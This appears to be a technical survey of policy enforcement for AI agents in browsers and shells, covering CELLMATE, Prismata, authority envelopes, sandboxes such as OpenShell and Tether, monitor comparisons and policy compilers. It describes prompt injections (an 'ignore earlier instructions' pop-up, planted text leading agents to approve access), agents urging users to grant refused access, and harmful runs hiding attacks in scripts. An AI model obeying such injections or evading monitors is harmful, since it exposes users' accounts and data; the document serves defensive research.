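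Filling in values such as the $50 limit was harder. On the 32 retail tasks that needed them, Claude got both the policies and the values right 97% of the time, GPT 84% and Gemini 81%. Models often left out a value that the request only implied. Some mistakes in choosing policies gave the agent too much power, and others gave it too little, as when one model let an agent create a list but not rename it, although the user had asked for both.

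These models are from 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But the researchers also rewrote the tasks so that each named its site and had realistic limits. People often leave out these details, and CELLMATE grants no access if a request like "purchase a coffee maker" doesn't name a site.

The researchers tested enforcement with WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against browser agents. Its attacks are weak, succeeding less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models they tried. The researchers therefore wrote scripts that directly carried out the attackers' 12 goals on GitLab, which included deleting projects and stealing access tokens, as if the attacker fully controlled the agent. CELLMATE blocked all 12 with policies that permitted only reading and writing GitLab issues.

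This is good evidence that the extension blocks requests its policy forbids. It doesn't measure how many attacks would succeed in practice, because the researchers chose goals that the policies ruled out. They left out WASP's attacks on a Reddit-style site, where the harm comes mostly from the content of a permitted comment. They also didn't measure how many ordinary tasks agents can complete under CELLMATE across different sites.

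CELLMATE added a modest delay. A script of 11 navigation steps on GitLab took 13.93 seconds on average without it, and 7.25% to 15% longer with it when sitemaps had 100 to 300 entries. The added time is far less than most agents spend waiting for their model.

CELLMATE doesn't track data flow, so if an agent reads a confidential page and then makes a permitted request, the extension doesn't check whether the request contains anything from that page. It also doesn't inspect WebSockets, connections that many sites use for live updates, often with their own message formats.

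The larger obstacle is writing the sitemaps and keeping them current. The researchers built one by hand for 51 GitLab functions, using the list of addresses in GitLab's open source code. Outsiders can't do that for a site whose code is private, though they could still observe its requests. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user may be no safer than without CELLMATE.

### Prismata: labels for the parts of a page

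*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, July 2026) is designed to work without any effort from site owners. It infers from the page itself what each button does and who wrote the text around it. This is difficult because an attacker may have written some of that text. A shop's page can contain the shop's own menus, a customer's review and an advertisement, and a model that reads all of it to decide what is safe can be compromised by an injection in the review.

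Prismata limits what the labelling model reads. A browser represents a page as a tree, in which a section might contain a panel that contains a button. For each button, link or form field, Prismata gives the model only the user's task, the element and the chain of elements that contain it. The model decides whether the task needs that element. A malicious review elsewhere on the page can't affect the decision about the "reset password" button, because the review isn't in the model's input.

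Untrusted text sometimes lies on that chain, so Prismata also reads the tree from the top down and labels each part by its author: the site's developer, a user, a third party such as a marketplace seller, or an outside source such as an advertiser. A heading like "Reviews" shows that users wrote what follows, so Prismata can label the whole section before a model reads the reviews. No part can have a more trusted label than the part that contains it. This idea comes from the Biba model, the source of the integrity labels in information-flow control.

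Each element *e* gets the lower of the two resulting permissions:

cap(*e*, task) = min(cap_gate(*e*, task), cap_biba(*e*, task))

Ordinary code then removes untrusted content that the task doesn't need. If the task needs some of it, such as reviews when a shopper wants the best-reviewed product, the agent can read that content but not click on it. The code also checks each action the agent takes and rejects any that target a forbidden element.

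This design depends on how real pages are built. Villa and colleagues examined 5,664 pages, using language models to mark the untrusted content. Of the 90,408 untrusted pieces they found, only 1.2% contained something an agent could click or fill in, and 0.1% did so without an earlier warning such as a heading.

They tested Prismata with GPT-5.4-mini on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. Three kinds of malicious pop-up tried to get the agent to click:

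| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | Tasks completed with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Says the task is finished | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Says to ignore earlier instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |

Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Attacks adapted to Prismata also failed on a set of 20 tasks. The test on WASP shows little, since only one of its 42 attacks succeeded even without Prismata. Prismata lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks by 3.3 percentage points, but the agent completed fewer than a third of them without it. The drop might be larger or smaller for a stronger agent that attempts longer tasks.

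Labelling increased the time spent on model requests over the 20 tasks from about 1,650 seconds to about 4,130, although Prismata can run some requests in parallel. With caching, the cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62.

Prismata reads only text, so it wouldn't catch an instruction hidden in an image. It also can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task already has, such as a fake review that persuades the agent to buy a worse product.

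### Approvals that the task never named

Both systems check the agent's side of the connection. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, October 2026) proposes a check at the website's server. It concerns two actions with lasting effects: approving another application's access to the user's account, and registering a webhook, an address to which a service will keep sending the account's data. Websites assume that the account's owner makes these choices, but an agent in a logged-in browser can also click the button.

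The test agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, were asked to summarise a page or finish some setup work. Neither task named an application to approve or an address to register. In all 73 runs without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action after reading planted text. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to treat only the user's task as authority, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 succeeded on pages with clearer labels, such as "OAuth consent", so testing on those pages alone would have made the instruction look like a strong defence.

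Hossen instead gives the server an "authority envelope" before the agent starts. The envelope lists the applications and accounts, or the webhook addresses, that the user's task names. For a request to summarise a page, the list is empty. The server refuses any approval or registration that isn't on the list. The agents still attempted one in all 70 attacked runs, and the server refused every time. In another 73 runs, the task named the action and the agents always completed it.

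The comparison has to cover the specific account. In one test, the user named one account and the page requested access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the server refused each time because the accounts didn't match. GPT-5.5 detected the difference in all eight of its runs and didn't try to approve the account.

These results show what the server can enforce once it has a correct list, but not how to get one from an ordinary request. The test program recognised only two sentence forms and treated every other task as authorising nothing. The server was Hossen's own, with no login step or extra confirmation. A real service would also need a way to identify sessions used by agents and a secure way to receive the list.

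The danger also remains after a refusal, because a user who trusts the agent's final report could grant the access themselves. In 49 of the 53 runs where the server refused to grant access, the agent told the user in that report to approve it as a next step.

The study also shows a limit of CELLMATE's approach. An extension could compare a webhook address with the user's task, because the address is in the request. But a request to approve access may not identify the application or the account, in which case only the server has that information.

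### What browsers enforce now

Google launched auto browse, an agent in Chrome that can open websites and click on a user's behalf, in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, had described its security design the month before:

- A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a page can't inject instructions into it directly.
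- Chrome limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first version tracked only the second list.
- A fixed check allows the model to open only known, public addresses when it writes an address itself, because an address can carry stolen data.
- Chrome asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before purchases, messages and other consequential actions.
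- A classifier looks for prompt injections on every page the agent sees.

The list of sites is the easiest part to enforce with certainty, but it doesn't close the semantic gap. If a task involves webmail, the list allows the agent to click on the webmail site but can't distinguish reading an email from deleting it. That distinction depends on the critic and the user's confirmations, which rely partly on a model's judgement. Parker gives no attack success rates.

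Google later extended some of its controls for companies. Berschadski (2026) says in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome's paid enterprise version applies data-loss rules to agents as it does to people, and that an agent can't reach data its user has no right to. Chrome's browsing history also marks pages the agent opened in the background. Kanchwala reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that when auto browse reached paying subscribers in India in October, they still had to approve sensitive actions.

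Administrators mostly work with lists of addresses. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists three settings for auto browse: one for the whole feature, one for allowed addresses and one for blocked addresses. The same page says auto browse isn't available to company-managed users. That conflicts with *New ways to navigate the AI era with Google’s enterprise platforms* (Still and Berschadski, 2026), which announced in April that administrators could switch it on for eligible US Google Workspace customers.

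AWS runs a browser for agents as part of AgentCore. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds support for Chrome policies and custom root CA* (2026) announced that customers could apply over 100 of Chrome's enterprise policies to this browser, for example to restrict an agent to particular web addresses. According to AWS's *Using browser enterprise policies*, administrators write these policies in JSON and can make them "managed", so that nothing in the session overrides them. But policies for AgentCore's gateway are written in Cedar, so a company that wants to keep its agents away from one supplier's systems may have to write the rule in two languages, even within this one product.

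Data-loss rules apply to content instead of addresses. Microsoft's Edge for Business browser can stop employees from sending sensitive information to AI services that their company doesn't manage. Microsoft's *New Inline Protection controls for AI apps in Edge for Business* (2025) describes blocking typed prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, in addition to existing controls on pasted text and uploaded files. Microsoft also blocks attempts to submit text through an unsupported browser and redirects the employee to Edge.

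Chrome can now enforce Microsoft's sensitivity labels too. Still and Berschadski give the example of blocking uploads or copying and pasting based on a Microsoft document's label. The two companies' products share labels but not a policy language. A rule about copying may not stop an agent from leaking a confidential document, because the agent can read it on the screen and type a paraphrase into another site.

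### Carrying a tool-call rule into a browser

The Cedar rule against outside email checks for an action called `SendEmail` and an argument called `recipient`. A sitemap for a webmail site could supply both by labeling the request that sends a message as `SendEmail` and reading the recipient from the request's contents. A Cedar engine could then apply the same rule to the click as to the tool call. CELLMATE has its own policy format, but the sitemap doesn't require it.

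A rule written for tool calls therefore applies in a browser only if a trusted map translates requests into actions. The map has to cover every way of doing the same thing. For example, besides sending an email, an agent can get mail to an outsider by setting up automatic forwarding or sharing a mailbox. The rule against `SendEmail` doesn't cover those requests if the map lists them under other names, and no rule covers them if the map omits them.

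The map also has to come from someone with no reason to falsify it. A shop has reason to describe its checkout correctly, but a malicious site could label a request `ViewPage` when it sends out whatever the agent has typed. WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets websites offer named tools to browser agents, raises the same problem. It would make tool-call rules easier to apply, because a site would offer a tool such as `place_order` instead of a button. But Montti (2026), in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, reports that Chrome's guidance warns of attackers manipulating agents through tools the agents trust.

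Rules about earlier actions need a map of what the agent reads as well as what it writes. Dogwood's rule against outside email, for example, applies once the agent has read a confidential file. A webmail site may fetch several messages before anyone opens them, so a request for a message doesn't prove that the agent read it. A cautious rule would treat every fetched message as read, but would then block more harmless email.

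With a good map, CELLMATE could stop the injected email (case 1) if the user's request gave the recipient's address, because the policy could permit only that address. Prismata would have more trouble, because the task requires sending an email, so it lets the agent use the "Send" button and doesn't check the recipient's address. Prismata could still prevent the leak by hiding the link to the confidential file, which the task doesn't need.

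Stopping the mistaken email (case 2) depends on the same address check. If the user gave only a name, the policy has no address to enforce, and CELLMATE has no record that the message contains confidential data. Chrome pauses before sending a message, which gives the user a chance to notice the wrong contact.

For the unapproved deletion (case 3), suppose the agent manages the database through a web page. If the page has a separate request for deleting a table, a sitemap can name that request `DropTable` and supply the table's name. If the page sends every command as text in the same kind of request, the rule has to interpret the text, as it would for a general database tool. Confirming approval is also a problem, because CELLMATE takes its facts from the request, the page and its own counters, and a statement on the page that a manager approved the deletion isn't proof. The server that manages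 the database could check the company's approval system and refuse an unapproved deletion, whether the command came from a click or a tool call.

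## Enforcing policies on shell commands

Coding agents do most of their work through a shell, a program that runs commands typed as text. A single command can have many effects. If an agent proposes `python update.py`, the tool call contains the script's name but not its contents. The script might correct a spelling mistake or delete a directory and upload a file. The agent may have just written the script, and the script may start other programs or download more code when it runs.

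Rules written for named tools do little to distinguish one shell command from another. In Cedar, every command would be the same action with one string of text as its argument. Reading the whole script doesn't always show what it will do, because its behaviour can depend on files and variables it reads as it runs. Running the command to find out is worse, because it may delete a file or send data outside the company before the policy can block it.

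The two identical uploads that defeat stateless rules, one harmless and one a leak, make a good test. A user lets an agent read a confidential inventory for local checks and send status reports to GitHub, but the inventory must stay private. With shortened file names, the agent runs:

```
curl --json @report.txt https://api.github.com    (1) upload the report
cp servers.csv report.txt                         (2) copy the inventory over it
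curl --json @report.txt https://api.github.com    (3) upload the report again
```

### OpenShell: lists of files and hosts

NVIDIA's OpenShell doesn't interpret commands at all. It runs the agent in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks anything outside a written policy. NVIDIA divides the policy into four layers:

| Layer | What it restricts | Can it change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
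| Files | Reading and writing outside the listed paths | No |
| Network | Connections to unlisted destinations | Yes |
| Processes | Gaining administrator rights and making dangerous system requests | No |
| Inference | Which model services receive the agent's prompts | Yes |

The file rules apply to a Python script just as they do to `cp`, so nobody has to predict what the script will do. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, agents such as Claude Code and Codex run unmodified in the sandbox, and a log records every decision to allow or deny.

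OpenShell fails the upload test, though. Sistla and colleagues wrote an OpenShell policy that lets the agent read the inventory, write the report and use `curl` to reach GitHub. OpenShell allows all three commands because the policy has no way to connect the body of an upload to the inventory. If the task didn't require the inventory, the policy could prevent the leak by leaving that file off the list of files the agent can read. Many coding tasks don't need confidential files, and for those a good list of files and hosts may be enough.

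### Rex: scripts without a general-purpose shell

AWS's Rex replaces the agent's shell with Rhai, a small scripting language with no built-in access to the computer (*Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*). A script can open, read or write a file only by calling functions that Rex supplies, and each function checks a Cedar policy before it acts.

AWS gives the example of a script that writes a greeting to a file and reads it back. The policy permits only opening and reading files, so the script stops with an error that includes the forbidden action and the file. Once the machine's owner changes the policy to also permit creating and writing files, the same script works.

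Rex gives Cedar's engine an action and a resource, the input Cedar was designed for, instead of a string of commands. Rex suits routine work on production servers, such as reading logs or restarting a service. It would suit a software developer's agent less well, because compilers, test programs and package managers aren't Rhai scripts, and someone would have to write a Rex function for each one the agent needs.

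Rex also checks each operation as the script reaches it, so a refusal does not undo what the script has already done. Since Cedar evaluates each operation separately, a policy that permits reading the inventory and writing the report also permits copying the inventory into the report. Freestone (2026), in *AWS Rex Is a Big Step for Agentic AI Security*, welcomed the release in May but argued that it does not address the data-security problem.

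### Strands Box: a shell that keeps a history

Strands Box, also from AWS, keeps the shell but supplies its own version. *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026) describes four checkpoints. Two are interpreters that run the agent's shell commands and Python code, and the other two handle its calls to MCP servers and its network traffic. The operating system prevents the agent from bypassing them. Each checkpoint applies a Dogwood policy, and all four write to a shared history. A rule can therefore block uploads after the agent reads customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script to read it.

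One rule from Strands Agents' *The Strands toolkit* forbids an agent to publish code with `git push` unless the tests have passed in the last hour. Without the longer names and a check that the argument exists, it reads:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"shell:spawn", resource)
when { context.input.program == "git" && context.input.arg1 == "push" }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"shell:spawn"::response{
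    input.program: "npm", input.arg1: "test", output.status: 0 }
};
```

Even this short rule is easy to get wrong. If `arg1` is the first word after `git`, the rule misses `git -C app push`, which pushes from the `app` folder. The rule also doesn't check whether the agent edited the code after the tests passed. A policy author could fix that with Dogwood's `since` operator, by requiring that the agent hasn't written to any file since the tests.

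Strands Box can also enforce limits over time, such as $100 a day through a payments service or three Slack messages in ten minutes. For services the administrator has configured, the agent holds only a placeholder API key, and the gateway inserts the real key as the request leaves.

On the upload test, Strands Box does better than OpenShell because its shell records which files each command reads and writes. A rule can block the upload of a file if an earlier command read the inventory and wrote that file. But the history holds events, not labels on files, so the rule has to spell out the route the data took. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file first, the author needs a second rule, and two temporary files need a third. With *m* kinds of copying action, covering routes of up to *k* copies takes

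*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

patterns. For three kinds of action and four copies, that is 120. The author could instead block uploads of every file written after the agent read the inventory. But that rule would also block a status report copied from a public template.

The history also has gaps, because the shell records file events only for the commands it implements itself. Other permitted programs, such as the archiving tool `tar`, run in a separate sandbox that doesn't record these events. Zorz adds that if an administrator grants the agent direct access to a file, reads and writes of that file never reach the policy engine. Zorz also quotes Brooker's warning that the interpreters add to the code that users must trust, so "bugs could mean bypassed policy". Having two interpreters in the monitor makes it hard to meet Anderson's third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to analyse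 completely. Strands Box is still a preview and runs only on Macs with Apple chips.

### How Tether checks a command

Tether, which researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities published in November 2026, lets the command run before deciding whether to accept its effects:

1. **Run the command on a disposable copy.** The command can read the real files, but Tether stores its changes in a temporary layer.
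2. **Observe it.** Tether records the command's system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, write data or connect to a server. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests.
3. **Translate.** A component called Isolate turns the system calls, of which there may be thousands, into a short sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including `read`, `copy`, `delete` and `uploadNet`.
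4. **Check.** The policy engine judges each action and updates the labels on the files.
5. **Commit or discard.** If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it throws them away.

Tether has to decide whether to allow a network request while the command is still running, based on the actions it has observed so far. It can drop a request that the policy forbids, but if the policy denies a later action in the same command, Tether can't recall a request it has already forwarded.

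For the upload test, the policy needs only one rule, which in simplified form is:

```
rule uploads: on uploadNet(file, host)
  if label[file] ⊑ Public then allow else deny
```

The symbol ⊑ means "no more restricted than". The inventory starts with the label Sensitive, and the report starts as Public.

| Command | Abstract action | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
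| 1. Upload | `uploadNet(report, GitHub)` | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy | `copy(inventory, report)` | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload | `uploadNet(report, GitHub)` | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

Copying a file also copies its label, however many temporary files the agent uses. A report copied from a public template keeps the label Public, so the agent can still upload it. If the agent overwrites the sensitive report with that template, the report becomes Public again.

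Tether also labels the agent's context. Running `cp` leaves this label unchanged because the model never sees the file's contents. If the agent prints the inventory to its terminal, the context becomes Sensitive, and so does anything the agent later writes from it.

System calls don't show what a program does with data internally. When a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether therefore treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote only the date. This avoids missing a leak but causes some false alarms.

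### One language for access, secrecy and trust

Tether's labels record secrecy, which runs from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and trust, which is either Trusted or Untrusted. Tether also records whether the agent has administrator rights. The following rules, simplified from the policy that Sistla and colleagues used in their tests, show the three kinds of control side by side:

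```
rule access:  on delete(path)
  if path not in ProtectedPaths then allow else deny

rule secrecy: on uploadNet(file, host)
  if (context ⊔ label[file]).secrecy ⊑ Internal then allow else deny

rule trust:   on escalatePrivilege(program)
  if context ⊑ (Internal, Trusted) then allow else deny
```

The first is ordinary access control and would work without labels. The second checks both the file and what the agent has read, since uploaded data could come from either. The third denies administrator rights to an agent that has read anything untrusted or more secret than Internal.

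An author can also build one policy on another. A policy that contains `require systemIntegrity` allows an action only if the `systemIntegrity` policy also allows it, and no local rule can override this requirement. A security team could write the required policy and let each project add its own rules. Unlike Strands Box and OpenShell, the test policy allows any action that no rule forbids.

Tether's language is part of Lean, so the policy that runs is also the one in the proofs. The test policy has 24 rules, along with many lists of paths and exceptions. For this policy, the researchers proved seven properties:

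- Secret data never enters the agent's context, provided that the context starts without any.
- The agent can't gain administrator rights after it observes sensitive, secret or untrusted data.
- The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- After it observes such data, it can't change even the excepted files, except for caches.
- Secret data stays on local hosts, and sensitive data reaches only those and the application's own services.
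- Nothing goes to a host on the blocklist.
- If a task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent communicates only with those, local hosts and the application's own services.

These properties hold for any sequence of actions, however long. This is an advance over Cedar, whose analysis covers one request at a time, and Dogwood, whose temporal conditions have no such analysis. A language model writes the proofs and Lean checks them. If a property is false, the model can look for a sequence of actions that violates it.

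The proofs cover abstract actions, but not the translation of shell commands into those actions. If Isolate missed a copy into the report, the report would keep its Public label, and the policy would allow an upload that should be blocked, even though the policy was applied correctly. The researchers therefore used automated testing and red-teaming to find and fix gaps in the translation.

### Results on two coding benchmarks

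Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. In the harmful runs, the agent pursues a harmful goal alongside its assigned task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a second model, here Claude Sonnet 5, reviews proposed commands. In one version, the reviewer also received Tether's policy and a short explanation of the notation.

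| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
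| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Both | Auto Mode | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Both | Auto Mode with policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts because the command line didn't show what the scripts would do. With the policy, it also allowed some requests to hosts that weren't on the list. Its verdict on the same run could change between attempts.

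The results differed between the two benchmarks. Of the 29 harmful runs that Auto Mode missed without the policy, 26 were from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, the reviewer with the policy missed two attacks and blocked about a third as many benign runs as Tether did. Some companies would accept those two misses to have fewer benign runs blocked. The reviewer was also given the policy in a formal notation, and it might have done better with the same rules in plain English.

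Most of Tether's 74 false alarms were arguably justified. In 50 of them, the agent edited a protected file that its task hadn't mentioned, often while installing a package. In another seven, it contacted a host that the task hadn't declared. A company might want Tether to ask a person in those cases, which the researchers suggest as an extension. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine. Such a search opens secret files too, so Tether has to treat the agent as having read them.

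Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor with Tether's rates would block about 46 benign runs for each attack it stopped.

### What "in scope" leaves out

The 100% figure applies only to runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues also left out runs they couldn't replay faithfully, for example because they couldn't imitate an outside service.

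They report that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require a judgement about content. For example, an agent might sabotage a program by editing a file that it has permission to edit, and no rule about files, hosts and labels can distinguish that edit from a repair. A judge model has an advantage in these runs, but the comparison with Auto Mode didn't measure that advantage because it used only runs that Tether could handle.

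A further 36.3% and 71.5% involve background processes or databases. Tether stops tracing when the main command finishes, so it can't follow a server that keeps running afterwards. It can detect a connection to a database but not what the query does. For now it can only block all such activity or ask the user. The researchers don't say how many of these runs were benign, and each benign run would cause a false alarm or an interruption.

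The paper gives no totals and doesn't make clear what these percentages are shares of. They could be shares of all the runs the researchers could replay, or only of those outside the main test. If they are shares of all replayable runs, the main test covered at most 35.5% of those runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 6.4% in LinuxArena.

There are also fewer than 344 separate attacks. MonitoringBenchHonest has only four harmful goals, so many of its 199 harmful runs share a goal. LinuxArena is more varied, with 81 harmful goals.

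The researchers also used the benchmarks to develop the rules, testing a policy proposed by a language model on benchmark runs and revising it until it met the seven properties without blocking too much benign work. They don't report testing the final policy on runs they hadn't used to develop it. The rules were the same for every task, but the labels and lists of permitted paths and hosts came from each task's description. The researchers didn't use the harmful goals to write those lists. The results show that one set of rules can fit both benchmarks, but a company's own agents might trigger more false alarms or expose missing rules.

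A replay also can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. The agent might find a permitted way to finish its task, or it might give up. Tracing slowed the experiments noticeably, though the researchers expect faster tools to help.

### The three test cases in a shell

Suppose the agent sends email by running a command that contacts the company's mail service. Tether treats both the injected email (case 1) and the mistaken email (case 2) as uploads of sensitive data to that service, because the action `uploadNet` names the host but not the recipient. It allows both if the company exempts the mail service, and otherwise blocks both, along with any email that sends the same file to a colleague. OpenShell's list of hosts can't distinguish recipients either, and it has no labels to identify sensitive data. A rule on a dedicated email tool can check the recipient, so the company could block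 the mail service in the sandbox and make the agent use the tool.

For the unapproved deletion (case 3), the agent might run a database program with `DROP TABLE` in the command. Tether and OpenShell can block the connection to the database, but they can't allow queries while refusing deletions. A Strands Box rule could search the command for those words, but it might miss a variant. Rex could handle the case precisely if someone added a function for deleting tables and Rex also received the approval record, because the earlier Cedar rule would then apply. Without such a function, it is safer to keep the production password out of the sandbox and have the agent request deletions through a separate tool that checks for approval.

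## Writing policies and checking that they say what was meant

A sandbox or gateway enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. If nobody writes any rules, the system allows every action, or blocks every action if it denies by default, however expressive its policy language is. Most companies already have written procedures for their staff, so much of the work is turning those procedures into rules that an engine can evaluate.

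### Who could write the rules

| Author | Can draw on | May miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security or compliance team | Laws, company procedures, past incidents | What each tool does and what its arguments are called |
| Developer | The tools, their arguments and the data behind them | Which actions need approval, and from whom |
| Website owner | What each request to the site does | The visiting agent's task and its user's employer |
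| User | The purpose of the task | Side effects, and details the request leaves out |
| Language model | Any text it receives, including tool descriptions | Exceptions that nobody wrote down |

No single author knows enough to write the rule against the unapproved deletion (case 3). The security team knows that deletions need approval, the developer knows which tools can delete a table, and the user knows which table should be deleted. AWS lets security, compliance and operations teams write rules without changing the agent's code. Those rules still have to use the developer's names for tools and arguments, and a model can translate the teams' prose into rules that use them.

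### From prose to Cedar and Dogwood

In June 2026, Mondl and colleagues described a system that translates an agent's instructions into Cedar:

1. A program reads the tool definitions and generates a schema, which lists the possible actions and the fields in each request.
2. A language model reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy, and drafts Cedar rules.
3. A "hard critic", made up of Cedar's own checking tools, looks for syntax errors, unknown fields, conflicts and rules that can never apply. The model gets up to three more tries to fix what it finds.
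4. A "soft critic", also a language model, compares the rules with the original text and scores them against a rubric.

The researchers tried this on an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent. An earlier team had written guardrails by hand for 23 of those rules. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks, their Cedar rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They take this as evidence of broader coverage, but they didn't measure how many blocks were correct or how much useful work remained possible. Rules that blocked every change would have blocked all 259. Some of the rules also came from an existing server's code instead of the written policy.

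AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a tool that splits a document into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express. It then translates the rest, using the real names and arguments of the agent's tools. Dogwood's compiler checks each translation and returns any errors for another attempt, up to a fixed number of rounds.

One sentence in AWS's example requires a supervisor's approval, given for that charge within the last 30 minutes, before any refund above $500. With shorter names, the translation is:

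```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m Action::"request_approval"::response{
    input.charge_id: context.input.charge_id,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

AWS gives four examples of rules that the tool should set aside:

- An instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest doesn't specify any action to allow or deny.
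- A rule to redact Social Security numbers asks the engine to change a call, which Dogwood can't do. Microsoft's specification could, with its `transform` verdict.
- A ban on wire transfers at weekends and on holidays needs a calendar, which Dogwood lacks.
- A limit of ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions needs a longer history than AgentCore's engine keeps.

If these rules aren't set aside, a model might produce a policy that compiles but enforces something else. AWS doesn't report how often its tool makes mistakes.

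### NOMOS: rules that can't work

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, give the model less freedom and measure its mistakes. Their compiler has four passes:

1. **Parse.** A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A model matches each clause to a condition from a list that a person has prepared, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and names the tools to block. It does this five times, and a majority vote decides which rules to keep.
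3. **Resolve.** A program compares each candidate rule with the tool definitions and repairs or rejects it.
4. **Materialize.** A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no agent could have helped a customer.

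The compiler detects this by comparing two sets. If *T* is the set of tools that a rule blocks and *E* is the set of tools that can satisfy its condition, the repaired rule blocks only

*T′* = *T* ∖ *E*,

which means the tools in *T* that are not in *E*. The other checks are equally simple and need neither a solver nor a model. They found these defects:

| Defect in a candidate rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
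|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy its condition | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation before merely reading data | 5 | 0 |
| Tests an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools when it should name particular ones | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

After repairs, votes and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. The researchers also switched off all the checks on a separate set of candidates, and 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules in that set could not work. Rules written by a frontier model still needed checks. One required authentication in the airline domain, which has no authentication tool, so it would have blocked every call.

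### Well formed, consistent and right

A program can establish that a rule is well formed, because the compiler knows the grammar and the schema lists every valid name.

A program can also check whether rules are consistent with each other, though how thoroughly depends on the language. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that analyses of Datalog aren't always complete when rules are recursive, which puts it between Cedar and the temporal conditions in Dogwood. NOMOS checks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so if each of two rules blocks the tool that would satisfy the other, the file loads without an error and the agent gets stuck.

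A rule can be well formed and still not do what its author intended. AWS's refund rule is well formed and closely follows the compliance team's sentence, but the approval tool receives only the charge, not the amount. A supervisor who approves a $600 refund therefore also allows a $2,000 one, and a second refund of the same charge, for the next half hour. The compliance team may not have meant to allow this, but its sentence doesn't rule it out.

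The airline policy in τ²-bench has a similar ambiguity. The agent must get a "yes" before it changes a booking, but the policy doesn't specify whether one "yes" can cover several announced changes, and a solver can't determine which reading the airline meant. Yu and colleagues' unguarded agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if every change needs its own "yes", and in 36.8% if one "yes" can cover a batch.

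Several methods can still help a person find mistakes:

- **Reading the rule beside its source.** AWS returns each Dogwood policy with the sentence it came from, and leaves the judgement to whoever owns the document.
- **Checking in both directions.** Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement has a rule (coverage) and that some requirement justifies every rule (faithfulness). Coverage matters because a missing clause causes no error. In the retail tests, 21 of the 40 violations that got past NOMOS fell under two clauses it had never translated.
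- **Replaying past work.** NOMOS runs new rules over recorded conversations that ended well. A phone company's policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler had produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, and the replay showed that it would have refused 47 of 49 such requests.

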